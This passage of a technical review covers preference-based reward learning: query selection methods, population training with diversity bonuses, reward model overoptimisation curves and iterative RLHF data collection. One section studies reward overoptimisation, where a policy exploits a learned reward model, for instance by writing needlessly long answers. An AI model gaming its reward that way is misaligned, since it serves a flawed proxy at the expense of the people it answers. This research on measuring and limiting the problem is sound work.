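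The next experiments involved landing a simulated spacecraft, driving on a motorway, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice. Each task had four features, which came from a different source for each task, such as a neural network trained on recorded driving. For each point a method proposed, the program showed the nearest behaviour in an existing collection. CMA-ES-IG again showed the best options, with an average quality of 0.47 to 0.66, against 0.38 to 0.58 for CMA-ES. Options chosen by information gain were mediocre, with an average quality of 0.01 or below, even though these behaviours did not form a regular ball in feature space.

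Information gain also gave the most accurate estimates in all four tasks. Dennler and colleagues aimed to show only that CMA-ES-IG was at most 0.03 worse, and they report that this held in every task. However, the paper's results for the voice task are inconsistent. The main table gives an alignment of 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain, a difference larger than 0.03, while the appendix gives 0.93 and 0.94.

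### Fourteen people and two robots

Dennler and colleagues also asked a convenience sample of 14 university students to teach two real robots. A JACO robot arm handed them a marker, a cup and a spoon. Blossom, a small table-top robot, made gestures to express happiness, sadness and anger. Each participant used all three methods with both robots, ranking three movements at a time. They could save a favourite for reference and ask at any time to see the movement the program predicted they would like best.

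After each session, participants rated how much the robot had adapted to them and how easy it was to teach. After finishing with each robot, they ranked the three methods. In the table, the ratings run from 0 to 8 and the ranks from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

| Measure | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot adapted | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
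| Overall rank | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG had its largest leads in the overall ranking, at 1.26 over CMA-ES and 1.75 over information gain, measured by Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Participants also thought the robot adapted more with CMA-ES-IG than with CMA-ES (g = 0.38) or information gain (g = 0.41), and they found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than CMA-ES (g = 0.56). These differences were all statistically significant, but CMA-ES-IG's lead over information gain in ease of use was not (g = 0.29, p = 0.223).

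The ratings only partly support the explanation that users dislike information gain because they see no progress. Plain CMA-ES also shows better and better options, so participants should have rated it as more adaptive than information gain. Its average rating was slightly higher, but the difference was far from significant (g = 0.04, p = 0.797). Perhaps people notice improvement only when the options are also easy to tell apart, but 14 participants are too few to settle this.

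The study also does not show that people taught the robots more accurately with CMA-ES-IG. Nobody knows a participant's true weights, and Dennler and colleagues relied on self-reports instead of, for example, asking people to rank the same movements twice. Only the simulations therefore support the claim that distinct options reduce ranking errors.

*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had already reported most of this evidence, including the simulations with 8, 16 and 32 features and the study with the same 14 people and the same average scores. The later paper adds the four-feature simulations, the four robot tasks and the formal version of the right-angle argument, but no new participants. The earlier algorithm also built its queries from medoids, which are actual samples near the middle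 of each cluster, instead of centroids. The participants presumably used that version, so their results may not apply exactly to the K-means version.

### Valuing an answer by the choice it improves

CMA-ES-IG raises the quality of queries indirectly, by drawing them from a search that is improving. Preferential Bayesian optimisation can build quality into the selection rule. It looks for a good option using only comparisons, and treats the user's utility (the value they place on each option) as an unknown function. It fits a Gaussian process to the answers, which gives every option, including unseen ones, an estimated utility and a standard deviation. An acquisition function uses both to choose the next comparison.

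Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, proposed an acquisition function called the expected utility of the best option (EUBO). They had in mind people who must weigh up several outcomes of slow experiments, such as competing measures of a vehicle's safety. For options A and B with utilities g(A) and g(B), the rule is

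EUBO(A, B) = E[max{g(A), g(B)}]

where E is an average over the posterior.

The reasoning starts with a program that must recommend one option after the user answers its next query. The value of the answer is how much it raises the expected utility of that recommendation. If the program would recommend the same option whatever the user said, the answer has no value, however much it reveals about the user's tastes.

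Suppose the program would recommend A after one answer to a two-answer query and B after the other. If the user makes no errors, asking them to choose between A and B directly is at least as good as any such query, because they always pick the better option. The program therefore only has to find the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. Lin and colleagues prove that when the user does make errors, the value of the chosen query is at most 0.43λ below the error-free optimum, where λ is the standard deviation of the error in judging each option.

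Suppose there are four independent options. Two have an estimated utility of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and two have an estimated utility of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. For two independent options with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, EUBO equals μ + σ/√π. The table compares EUBO with the information gain for a Bradley–Terry user and with the value of an error-free answer.

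| Pair | EUBO | Information gain (nats) | Improvement in the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 0.5 | 3.28 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Information gain picks the first pair because the program is less certain which of its two options is better. The answer would raise the winner's expected utility to 0.56, but the program would still recommend an option with expected utility 3. EUBO picks the second pair, where the answer raises the expected utility of the recommendation from 3 to 3.28. Errors can cancel much of this improvement, since the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.21 when λ = 0.5.

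Lin and colleagues tested the rule on simulated decision-makers who chose the worse option 10 per cent of the time. On four design problems, EUBO found designs at least as good as the other rules did. Information gain did almost as well when the program limited both rules to outcomes that it predicted some design could achieve. Without this limit, EUBO selected queries about impossible outcomes and did worse. The relevance of the queries therefore mattered as well as the scoring rule, much as it did for policies in simulated locomotion.

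### EUBO and related methods with people

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) used EUBO with people adjusting text summaries or the colours of photographs. It analysed data from 360 participants, divided between six ways of giving feedback. One of these used EUBO for pairs, and three used an extension of it for longer lists. The study shows that EUBO works in live use, but it compared interfaces, not query rules, so it provides no evidence that EUBO chooses better questions than information gain.

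In the study, participants who ranked lists declared significantly more ties than those who compared pairs. The program discarded these ties because EUBO cannot represent indifference. If a search produces more and more options of similar quality, a program that discards ties will waste a growing share of its users' effort.

Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) also encountered near-ties in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*. Their program, MultiBO, helps a user reach an image they have in mind by showing four versions per round for 50 rounds. It places the versions between the best so far and the most promising untested one, and adds random variation so they don't look too similar. When all four were about equally close to the target, the user's choice carried little information and the search stalled. Thirty volunteers judged MultiBO's final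 images closer to the target than those of rival methods, but most of those methods weren't directed at that target. Rajagopalan and colleagues didn't compare their way of choosing options with EUBO or information gain.

### Learning the whole reward or finding one good option

EUBO or CMA-ES-IG suits a user who wants a single gesture from a robot, because knowing in detail how they would rank poor gestures is of little use. Information gain is the better choice if the reward model has to work in situations that the queries didn't cover. For example, when a user compares two mediocre handovers of a cup, the robot can learn how much they care about speed relative to height, and apply this to an object it has never handled.

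The two aims differ least when the true reward is a weighted sum. The same weights then apply everywhere, so comparisons between mediocre options also help to identify the best one. This explains how choosing queries for information gain could produce the most accurate estimates in the small simulations while showing only mediocre behaviour. A neural reward model may be accurate about mediocre behaviour and wrong about good behaviour, so there is a stronger case for including good options in its queries. However, neither CMA-ES-IG nor EUBO has been tested with a policy training on a neural reward model at the same time.

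In such a loop, EUBO would direct queries to behaviour that the reward model scores highly, so raters could correct scores that are too high, as they can with recent queries. It could also find behaviour scored too low if the model is uncertain enough about that behaviour. In the example above, pairing an option at 3 with one at 0 gives a EUBO of 3.00 if the weaker option has a standard deviation of 1, but 3.26 if its standard deviation is 3, which is almost as high as for the two good options. EUBO would miss such underrated behaviour if the model understates its uncertainty, as an ensemble does when its members share an error.

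EUBO also penalises near-copies less than information gain does. Suppose the best option has an estimated utility of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Pairing it with a near-copy, so that the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.05, gives a EUBO of 3.32. Pairing it with an independent option at 3.0 that has the same standard deviation as the best option gives 3.46, so EUBO selects the independent option even though it is probably worse. But if optimisation has removed every good alternative, pairing the best option with its near-copy scores higher than any pair of poor options, and EUBO selects a query that the rater can hardly answer.

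## Training several distinct policies to produce the comparisons

EUBO and similar rules can only choose among the alternatives available, and a single policy produces fewer of them as it improves during training. PB², a method from Driss and colleagues, trains three policies at once and encourages two of them to behave differently, so that raters can compare one policy's behaviour with another's.

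The three agents share one reward model, but each has its own networks and replay buffer. One agent, the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. The other two, the explorers, maximise the learned reward plus a bonus for visiting states that reveal which agent is acting.

Training starts without feedback, and every agent earns reward for reaching rarely visited states. At each later feedback session, the program takes recent trajectories from every agent, as QPA does for a single agent, and pairs segments at random. After a teacher answers, the program refits the reward model and recalculates the rewards stored in all three buffers. If the random draw ignores which agent produced a segment, about two-thirds of the pairs will compare two different agents and the rest will compare an agent with itself.

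### A bonus for being recognisable

A small neural network called the discriminator looks at a state and estimates the probability that each agent was the one that visited it. It trains on equal numbers of states from all the agents. When agent i visits state s, its bonus is

λ log q(i|s)

where q(i|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct agent and λ sets the strength of the bonus.

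With three agents, the discriminator assigns each a probability of 1/3 when it is guessing, so log q is about −1.10. When it is certain and correct, log q is 0. At λ = 0.25, the value used for simulated walking and running, the bonus therefore ranges from about −0.27 to 0 per state between these two cases. The reward model's output lies between −1 and 1 per step, so an agent can gain overall by giving up a noticeable amount of learned reward to become recognisable, but not by giving up a large amount. If the discriminator is confidently wrong, the bonus falls further, reaching −0.75 when q is 0.05.

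Written this way, the bonus is never positive, so qualifying for it can only lower an explorer's reward. The detailed algorithm corrects this by subtracting log p(i), where p(i) is the chance of picking agent i at random. The result is 0 for a random guess and 1.10 for certainty. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) gives a general range of 0 to log N for N behaviours. Driss and colleagues then rescale the result using running statistics and clip it between −2 and 2. At λ = 0.25, the bonus can therefore add or subtract up to 0.5 per step. The range of 0.27 applies only before the rescaling.

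The formula comes from *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), which used it to teach simulated robots without any task reward. The method, DIAYN, trains one policy that receives a skill number as an extra input, and rewards it for reaching states from which a discriminator can infer that number. A simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The discriminator takes only states as input, not actions, because an onlooker can't see an action that changes nothing, such as how hard a robot grips a cup that stays still. This also suits preference queries, where the rater is the onlooker.

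Driss and colleagues use separate networks instead of a skill number so that each agent can have its own role and the anchor can replace an explorer that fails.

### Paying the bonus only to agents that do well

Without some limit, an explorer could collect its bonus by doing something unusual and useless. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020) introduced a method called SMERL, which learns several distinct ways of solving one task so that at least one still works when conditions change. SMERL rewards distinctness only if a policy performs close to the best possible return, which somebody has to supply. In preference learning nobody knows that return, so PB² uses the anchor's instead. An explorer receives the bonus only if

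Rᵢ ≥ 0.9 × R_anchor

where both returns are running averages of recent episodes, scored by the current reward model. Suppose the anchor earns 0.80 per step. An explorer that earns 0.75 gets the bonus, and one that earns 0.70 goes back to maximising the learned reward alone until it catches up.

The rule depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fix. The paper doesn't discuss this weakness. If the anchor earns 100 over an episode of 1,000 steps and an explorer earns 85, the explorer misses the threshold of 90. If the reward model had scored every step 0.1 higher, it would have predicted the same answers, but the returns would be 200 and 185, and the explorer would pass the new threshold of 180. If the anchor's return were −100, the threshold would be −90, and an explorer would have to beat the anchor to qualify.

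### After each reward update

New answers can change which behaviour counts as good, so PB² switches the bonus off after each update, typically for 5,000 steps, to let all the agents adjust to the revised reward. In the walking and running tasks, feedback sessions are 20,000 steps apart, so the bonus is off for about a quarter of the time. In the navigation experiments, the listed intervals range from 2,000 to 10,000 steps. With the shortest intervals, the bonus must have been off for fewer than 5,000 steps, or it would never have come back on before the next session.

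After each session, the program also copies the anchor's policy and Q-function into both explorers. This gives them what the anchor has learned and stops them from drifting away from the task, but it makes the three policies identical, so the bonus has to separate them again.

Methods of this kind can get stuck when the policies don't yet differ. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, in which the policies learn to differ by following the discriminator, but the discriminator can't learn to separate them until they differ. If q is 1/3 for every agent in every state, the bonus is the same everywhere and gives the policies no incentive to diverge.

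PB² has some protection against this. Each explorer keeps its own replay buffer, which still contains the behaviour that set it apart before the copying, and the discriminator keeps its weights. The explorers' random actions also produce small differences that the bonus can amplify. When Driss and colleagues removed the copying in three walking and running tasks, performance fell noticeably, especially late in training.

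### Results in navigation

The first experiments used very small feedback budgets. In 2D Navigation, an agent crosses an open square to reach the opposite corner, much as in Hu and colleagues' task. In PointMaze, the agent steers a point through corridors, and the true reward is higher along the correct route. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the true return over five runs. RUNE is the earlier method that adds an exploration bonus for reward uncertainty.

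| Task | Queries | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Navigation | 4 | −211 ± 59 | −406 ± 165 | −324 ± 66 | −360 ± 79 |
| 2D Navigation | 6 | −141 ± 49 | −285 ± 160 | −156 ± 41 | −205 ± 110 |
| 2D Navigation | 8 | −179 ± 71 | −235 ± 155 | −196 ± 96 | −251 ± 82 |
| 2D Navigation | 10 | −127 ± 19 | −112 ± 24 | −165 ± 71 | −147 ± 63 |
| PointMaze | 8 | 19 ± 4 | 31 ± 37 | 33 ± 31 | 36 ± 36 |
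| PointMaze | 12 | 85 ± 45 | 64 ± 55 | 81 ± 63 | 58 ± 38 |
| PointMaze | 16 | 132 ± 29 | 116 ± 19 | 91 ± 60 | 66 ± 39 |
| PointMaze | 20 | 146 ± 29 | 111 ± 14 | 98 ± 53 | 90 ± 50 |

In 2D Navigation, PB² does best with four queries but no longer leads QPA at ten. In PointMaze, by contrast, it trails every other method at eight queries and leads them all at 20. Its largest advantages over QPA, at four queries in 2D Navigation and 20 in PointMaze, are each about two and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive for five runs.

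Another reason for caution is that PointMaze scores varied widely before the methods had really begun to differ. All the methods choose their first batch of queries at random, and after that batch scores already ranged from 36 for QPA to 72 for RUNE. That gap is as large as PB²'s final lead over QPA.

PEBBLE draws its queries from old behaviour, which makes them varied as well as stale. With six or eight queries in 2D Navigation, it nearly matched PB² and did better than QPA. On tasks this small, some variety seems to help even when it comes from behaviour that the policy has abandoned.

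Drawing queries from recent behaviour can leave an early error in the reward model uncorrected, as happened to QPA but not PB² in one PointMaze run. After the first four answers, both methods' reward models favoured the upper left of the maze, although the goal is elsewhere. QPA's agent kept returning there, so its new queries showed little else, and it was still there after 20 queries. By 12 queries, one of PB²'s three agents had found a better route. Comparing that route with the other agents' behaviour corrected the reward model, and by 16 queries all three were heading the right way. This is a single run, so it doesn't show how often PB² recovers like this.

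### Results with a teacher that can't separate close returns

The walking and running experiments tested distinguishability more directly. Driss and colleagues used their harsher teacher, which labels close pairs at random, with thresholds of ε = 0, 0.05 and 0.1. They ran five seeds, with budgets of 100 queries for Cheetah run and Walker walk, 250 for Walker run and 1,000 for Quadruped walk.

With a perfect teacher (ε = 0), PB² and QPA performed about equally well. As ε grew, performance fell more for QPA and PEBBLE than for PB², most clearly on Quadruped walk and Walker walk. On Walker walk with ε = 0.1, PB² reached a return of about 750, against about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE.

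PB² had an advantage only when close pairs got random labels. If the advantage came only from exploring more, PB² should also have won with the perfect teacher. The pattern therefore suggests that PB² queried fewer close pairs, and it is better evidence for this than the size of any one lead. Counting the pairs that fell inside the threshold under each method would test this explanation directly.

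PB² also collects three times as much behaviour as QPA if the 500,000 training steps apply to each agent, because all three of its agents act at every time step. An ablation on Walker walk suggests that the extra behaviour isn't the main reason for its success. With λ = 0, PB² still trained three agents but without the bonus, and it performed worse than with λ between 0.1 and 0.25. It also did worse at λ = 1, presumably because the explorers strayed too far from the task.

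Three or four agents worked best. Two did well early but finished lower, and five were no better than four. Driss and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement with five to the budget of ten queries per session. Five agents form ten pairings, so each pairing gets about one query, compared with about three when there are three agents. The best value of λ seems to depend on the task, since the navigation experiments used 0.5 instead of 0.25.

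### Does the threshold protect performance?

Driss and colleagues say that the return threshold guarantees performance at least as good as a single agent's. But the program checks the threshold using the learned reward, and the guarantee matters only if it holds for the true reward. Suppose the reward model gives the anchor a return of 100 and an explorer 95. The explorer qualifies, but if the model overestimates the explorer's reward, its true return might be half the anchor's. The threshold check can't detect this error because it uses the same reward model.

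The anchor doesn't provide the guarantee either. It ignores the bonus, as a single agent would, but its reward model learns from different queries. With random pairs from three agents, only one query in nine compares two anchor segments, and four in nine include none. If the explorers spend their time on behaviour that turns out to be irrelevant, the anchor learns from a poorer reward model than QPA would have had with the same budget.

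PB²'s average fell below QPA's with ten queries in 2D Navigation and with eight in PointMaze. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't show that PB² is worse there, but they don't support a guarantee either. The threshold withdraws the bonus from an explorer whose learned return falls too far behind, which limits how much learned reward the explorers give up to be different.

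### Getting variety from uncertainty about the reward

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, would make the discriminator unnecessary. Each agent would draw a reward at random from the posterior and optimise it as if it were the true one. If many rewards are consistent with the answers so far, the agents can optimise different ones, and they will behave differently wherever the answers leave room for disagreement.

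*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that keeps one posterior over the reward of each action in each state and another over how the environment responds to actions. In each round, the algorithm draws two samples from each posterior to form two possible environments, computes the best policy for each, and runs both policies once. The user then says which trajectory was better, and the algorithm updates the posteriors.

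The queries are therefore more varied while the posterior is wide, because the two draws usually lead to different policies. As the posterior narrows, the draws lead to the same policy, which is harmless if the posterior is right, because there is little left to learn. In the version that Novoseller and colleagues analyse, each trajectory is represented by counts of how often it took each action in each state. The update depends only on the difference between the two sets of counts, so two identical trajectories leave the estimated reward unchanged.

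They prove a bound on the algorithm's regret, the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy. For S states, A actions and T time steps, the regret eventually grows in proportion to

S √(2AT log A)

With six states and two actions this is about 10√T, so when training lasts 100 times longer, the average loss per step falls to a tenth. The proof assumes that the probability of a preference rises linearly with the reward difference, and it describes only long-run behaviour. As one step of the proof shows, the method keeps exploring because the posterior for a rarely tried action stays wide. Eventually the program draws a high reward for that action, and a policy tries it.

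The experiments used simulated users and small problems, with 100 runs of each. The algorithm clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and came close to one that received the true reward at every step. In one problem, a small reward is easy to find and can keep the agent from reaching a larger one. Most versions of the algorithm learned this problem better from slightly noisy answers than from almost perfect ones, because accurate early answers made it harder for the agent to leave the small reward.

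When the reward model is a neural network, an ensemble of reward models has to approximate the posterior. In the revised version of their paper, Driss and colleagues compared PB² with a Thompson-sampling population, in which different sampled rewards are supposed to make the agents behave differently, without a discriminator. The population performed much like QPA on the walking and running tasks, so having several reward models brought little of the benefit that PB² got from its bonus.

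The likely reason is that the ensemble's members became too similar. They all fit the same comparisons, and once they agree about what scores best, agents that optimise them behave similarly. An exact posterior stays wide wherever there is no data, but nothing forces separately trained networks to disagree there. The 2D Navigation result fits this explanation. With six queries, the Thompson-sampling population was closer to PB² than to QPA, and six answers leave much more room for disagreement than a hundred. But similar returns are only indirect evidence that the ensemble lost diversity, and a larger or more carefully varied ensemble might stay diverse for longer.

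### Differences that matter to a rater

Every teacher in the PB² experiments was a program that compared true returns. The experiments show that the two options in PB²'s queries differ enough in true reward for such a program to tell them apart, but they didn't test whether people find the queries easier to answer.

The discriminator's bonus rewards agents for being easy to tell apart, whether or not their returns differ. In 2D Navigation, one agent could reach the goal by a path that bulges to the left of the diagonal and another by its mirror image on the right. The discriminator can tell these agents apart in almost every state, so both earn close to the full bonus. But each point on one path is as far from the goal as its mirror image, so the two segments have equal returns and a person would have no reason to prefer either.

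Small differences can also be enough for the discriminator to tell agents apart. If two agents hold a robot's body at average heights five millimetres apart, and each agent's height varies by only a millimetre, the discriminator can identify them almost perfectly, while a rater watching a short clip would probably notice nothing. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different. To address this, they make each skill act as randomly as possible, so that only skills that are far apart remain recognisable. PB² trains its agents with SAC, which also rewards random actions, but this still pushes the agents apart only in their states.

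Another approach is to ask people what counts as different. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, show an evaluator three solutions and ask which of the last two is more similar to the first. A program places every solution at a point in a space with a few dimensions and adjusts the placement to fit the answers. If the evaluator says that solution 1 is more like 2 than 3, the loss is

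max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

where D is the distance between two points and m is a margin. With m = 1 and distances of 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is 0.5, and training moves 1 and 2 closer together or 3 further away. The loss reaches zero when 3 is further from 1 than 2 is by at least the margin.

The search then divides this space into cells and keeps the best solution it finds in each. It collects new similarity judgements as it runs, because the first ones compare random, mostly poor solutions, whose differences may not be the ones that matter among good solutions. Similarity queries can therefore go stale, as preference queries do. On a simulated robot arm, with a program supplying the judgements, updating the measure during the search scored 72.5 out of 100 for quality and diversity combined, compared with 54.5 when all the judgements were collected at the start and 74.8 when the true measure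 was used.

Ding and colleagues also tested a version that generates images, in a blind study with 50 participants. Participants preferred its sets of images in 58 per cent of responses, and sets chosen from ordinary samples for their match to the prompt in 32 per cent. They judged the new method's set more diverse in 67 per cent of responses and the other set more diverse in 25 per cent. The similarity judgements used in the search came from a model trained on human data, not from people answering live.

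*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also learns a measure of difference from people's answers and combines it with the same kind of search. Its final solutions were more diverse, by the standard people expressed in their feedback, than those from methods without feedback.

Neither method learns what people consider better. In the image experiments, for instance, a separate model scored how well each picture matched its prompt. A learned measure of difference could replace the discriminator in PB², so that the explorers would get their bonus for differences that people notice. The similarity questions would use up part of the feedback budget for preference queries, which is a serious drawback when that budget is only 10 or 20 answers. People's idea of similarity may also not track quality. For example, they would correctly call the two mirror-image paths different but be unable to rank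 them.

### Keeping a different reward for each group of raters

So far, all the agents have been meant to optimise a single true reward. When raters want different things, a single reward model has to average over their preferences, and a population trained on it will produce several versions of a compromise. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduces POPL, which keeps a population of rewards or policies so that each group of raters can have one that suits it. POPL doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

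The program starts with a random set of candidate rewards and puts the recorded preferences in random order. It goes through the preferences one at a time, discarding every candidate that ranks the pair the wrong way round, until one candidate is left or the preferences run out. It skips any preference that none of the remaining candidates agrees with, since that preference probably contradicts an earlier one. The survivor joins the next generation. The program repeats this selection with a new random order for each place in the population, then adds small random changes to the survivors and starts again with them.

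Suppose half the raters want a robot to move quickly and half want it to move gently. When a preference for speed comes first, the gentle candidates drop out, and later preferences for gentleness have no effect if no fast candidate satisfies them. The reverse happens when a preference for gentleness comes first. Using different orders therefore lets both kinds of candidate survive, but a reward that partly satisfies both groups tends to drop out early in either order.

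Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested POPL on human comparisons of language-model responses, some favouring helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which were which. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, POPL, averaging over 100 rewards, scored the harmful response higher 17.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25.1 per cent for a standard reward model. On ordinary prompts, POPL was slightly worse at picking the more helpful response, at 66.1 per cent compared with 68.2 per cent.

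This experiment used comparisons that had already been collected, so it shows that POPL can preserve disagreement among recorded answers but not how to choose the next queries. POPL's rewards could in principle supply a Thompson-sampling population that collapses less easily, because selection favours candidates that satisfy different sets of preferences. But this effect depends on the answers contradicting each other. If all the raters agree, a candidate that satisfies every preference survives whatever order the preferences are considered in, and only random changes keep the population varied.

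## Refreshing comparison data as a language model changes

Language-model developers usually collect comparisons in large batches, fit a reward model to them and then train the policy against it for a long time. By the end, the policy produces responses unlike the ones the raters compared, which is another case of query-policy misalignment. To correct this, developers usually collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, refit the reward model and train again.

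### How a policy outgrows its reward model

Training normally maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage of training:

E[r̂(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, r̂ the learned reward and τ the penalty strength. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. For a given prompt, the best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r̂/τ) and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

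Suppose that 1 per cent of the reference policy's answers are very long. A batch of 1,000 comparisons, with two answers each, then contains about 20 very long answers. If most of those were good, the reward model may learn to score very long answers 5 points above the rest. With τ = 1, their combined weight rises from 0.01 to 1.48, while the other answers keep a weight of 0.99. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then 2.1 nats, and about 60 per cent of its answers are very long, so most of the scores that guide training rest on about 20 examples.

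Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) illustrate the same problem with answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They report seeing optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, adds that the initial model's responses mostly have low rewards, so the reward model has little data on good responses and becomes less reliable as the policy improves.

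### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move before a fixed reward model's scores become misleading. In place of human labellers, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against them and tracked the gold score.

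They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone, draws n responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, the gold scores fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

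The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both values depend on the method, the reward model's size and the amount of data.

The slope of the best-of-n formula is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. It falls to 0.6 at d = 3, or the best of about 22,000, and to zero at d = 4, although the learned reward keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

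Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation, and a larger policy didn't increase it. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

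They attribute β mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data, which suggests that fresh comparisons should help. To estimate the benefit, they assumed that a policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, and that α and β stay the same. The final gold score is then

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Collecting data over k rounds therefore adds βd log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues calculated this result but did not test it experimentally, and they expected it to fail if the steps became very short.

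These curves come from GPT-3 models, and later work has extended them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward, so overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model.

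Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a simple formula. In their theoretical model, responses have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy limited to a KL divergence of K can gain at most

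σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit on K comes from how far the policy may move. The limit on M exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Increasing K faster than log(pM) adds no gain and risks overoptimisation.

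Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 80.3 per cent for √M. With noisy labels, log M fitted that model's results slightly better than √(log M) did. The experiments are strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

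All the pairs came from one fixed policy, and the theory assumes that nobody uses information about the reward to choose them. Repeated collection breaks this assumption because the second round's responses come from a policy that has learned from the first round's answers. The limit on M therefore doesn't apply directly to repeated collection, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

### Collecting comparisons in rounds at Anthropic and Meta

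*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its comparisons through a procedure called iterated online RLHF. In each round, the latest policy generates new responses, crowdworkers compare them, and the developers retrain the reward model before training the policy again. One purpose was to collect more comparisons between high-scoring responses, which were in short supply.

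New rounds also add data, so a policy could improve just because the dataset is larger. To control for this, Bai and colleagues compared two policies that each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One used only their base dataset, which mostly came from early models. The other used equal parts from the base dataset, rejection sampling (also called best-of-n) and the online rounds. Crowdworkers compared the two policies' responses at several points in training.

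*RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing such methods, credits this project and Meta's Llama 2 with showing that repeated collection can significantly improve a model. It also notes that outsiders can't fully check those results because the data, models and training details are not completely public.

Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 every week. Touvron and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that 14 batches provided more than a million comparisons covering helpfulness and safety. Later batches were generally larger because Meta had hired more annotators and they had become faster. Meta also included more multi-turn conversations in later batches to make the data more complex.

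Meta's annotators for Llama 2 chose the better response and rated how much better it was on a four-level scale. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their training data, explains that Meta used this rating to set a margin in the reward model's loss. The margin trained the model to score two responses further apart when annotators saw a larger difference between them. In a typical loss of this kind, a difference of 1 in the predicted rewards gives a loss of 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Meta also trained its reward models on public comparisons from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, which it had used to get started while its own annotators were still working, so the models learned partly from responses that no version of Llama 2 had written.

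The ratings are direct human evidence that comparisons become harder as a policy improves. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to newer models giving annotators two equally good responses, though equally good responses can still look different. The mix of annotators and conversations also changed during this time, so better models may not account for the whole trend.

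If annotators picked the better response in such a pair 55 per cent of the time, each choice would carry at most 0.005 nats of information, about a seventieth of what a choice that is right 90 per cent of the time can carry. The strength rating recovers some of the lost information, because "negligibly better" indicates that the two rewards should be close.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

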